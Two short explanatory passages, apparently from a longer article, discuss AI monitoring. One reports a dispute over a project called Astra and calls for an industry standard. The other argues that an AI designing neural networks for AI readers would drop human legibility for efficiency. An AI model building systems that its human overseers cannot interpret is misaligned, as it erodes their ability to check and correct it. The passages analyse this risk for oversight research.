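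Knowing about the problem hasn't settled it. TNW (2026), a technology news site, points out that people on both sides of the dispute over Astra had worked together on the 2025 paper, which urged developers to consider how their decisions affect monitoring. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI employee, responded to Pachocki by asking for an industry-wide standard, since other companies might go further even if OpenAI does not. Competing superhuman AIs would have the same difficulty unless they were better than humans at making and enforcing agreements.

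A superhuman designer's main advantage would be in finding legible designs that sacrifice less efficiency. People could copy such a design, but it would help them interpret the network only if they could read the result too. An AI that builds networks for itself to read doesn't have to meet that requirement, and its networks would often be more efficient without it. People who commission the work could insist that human readers pass the tests too, but they would then lose efficiency to a restriction that a rival with only AI readers could avoid.
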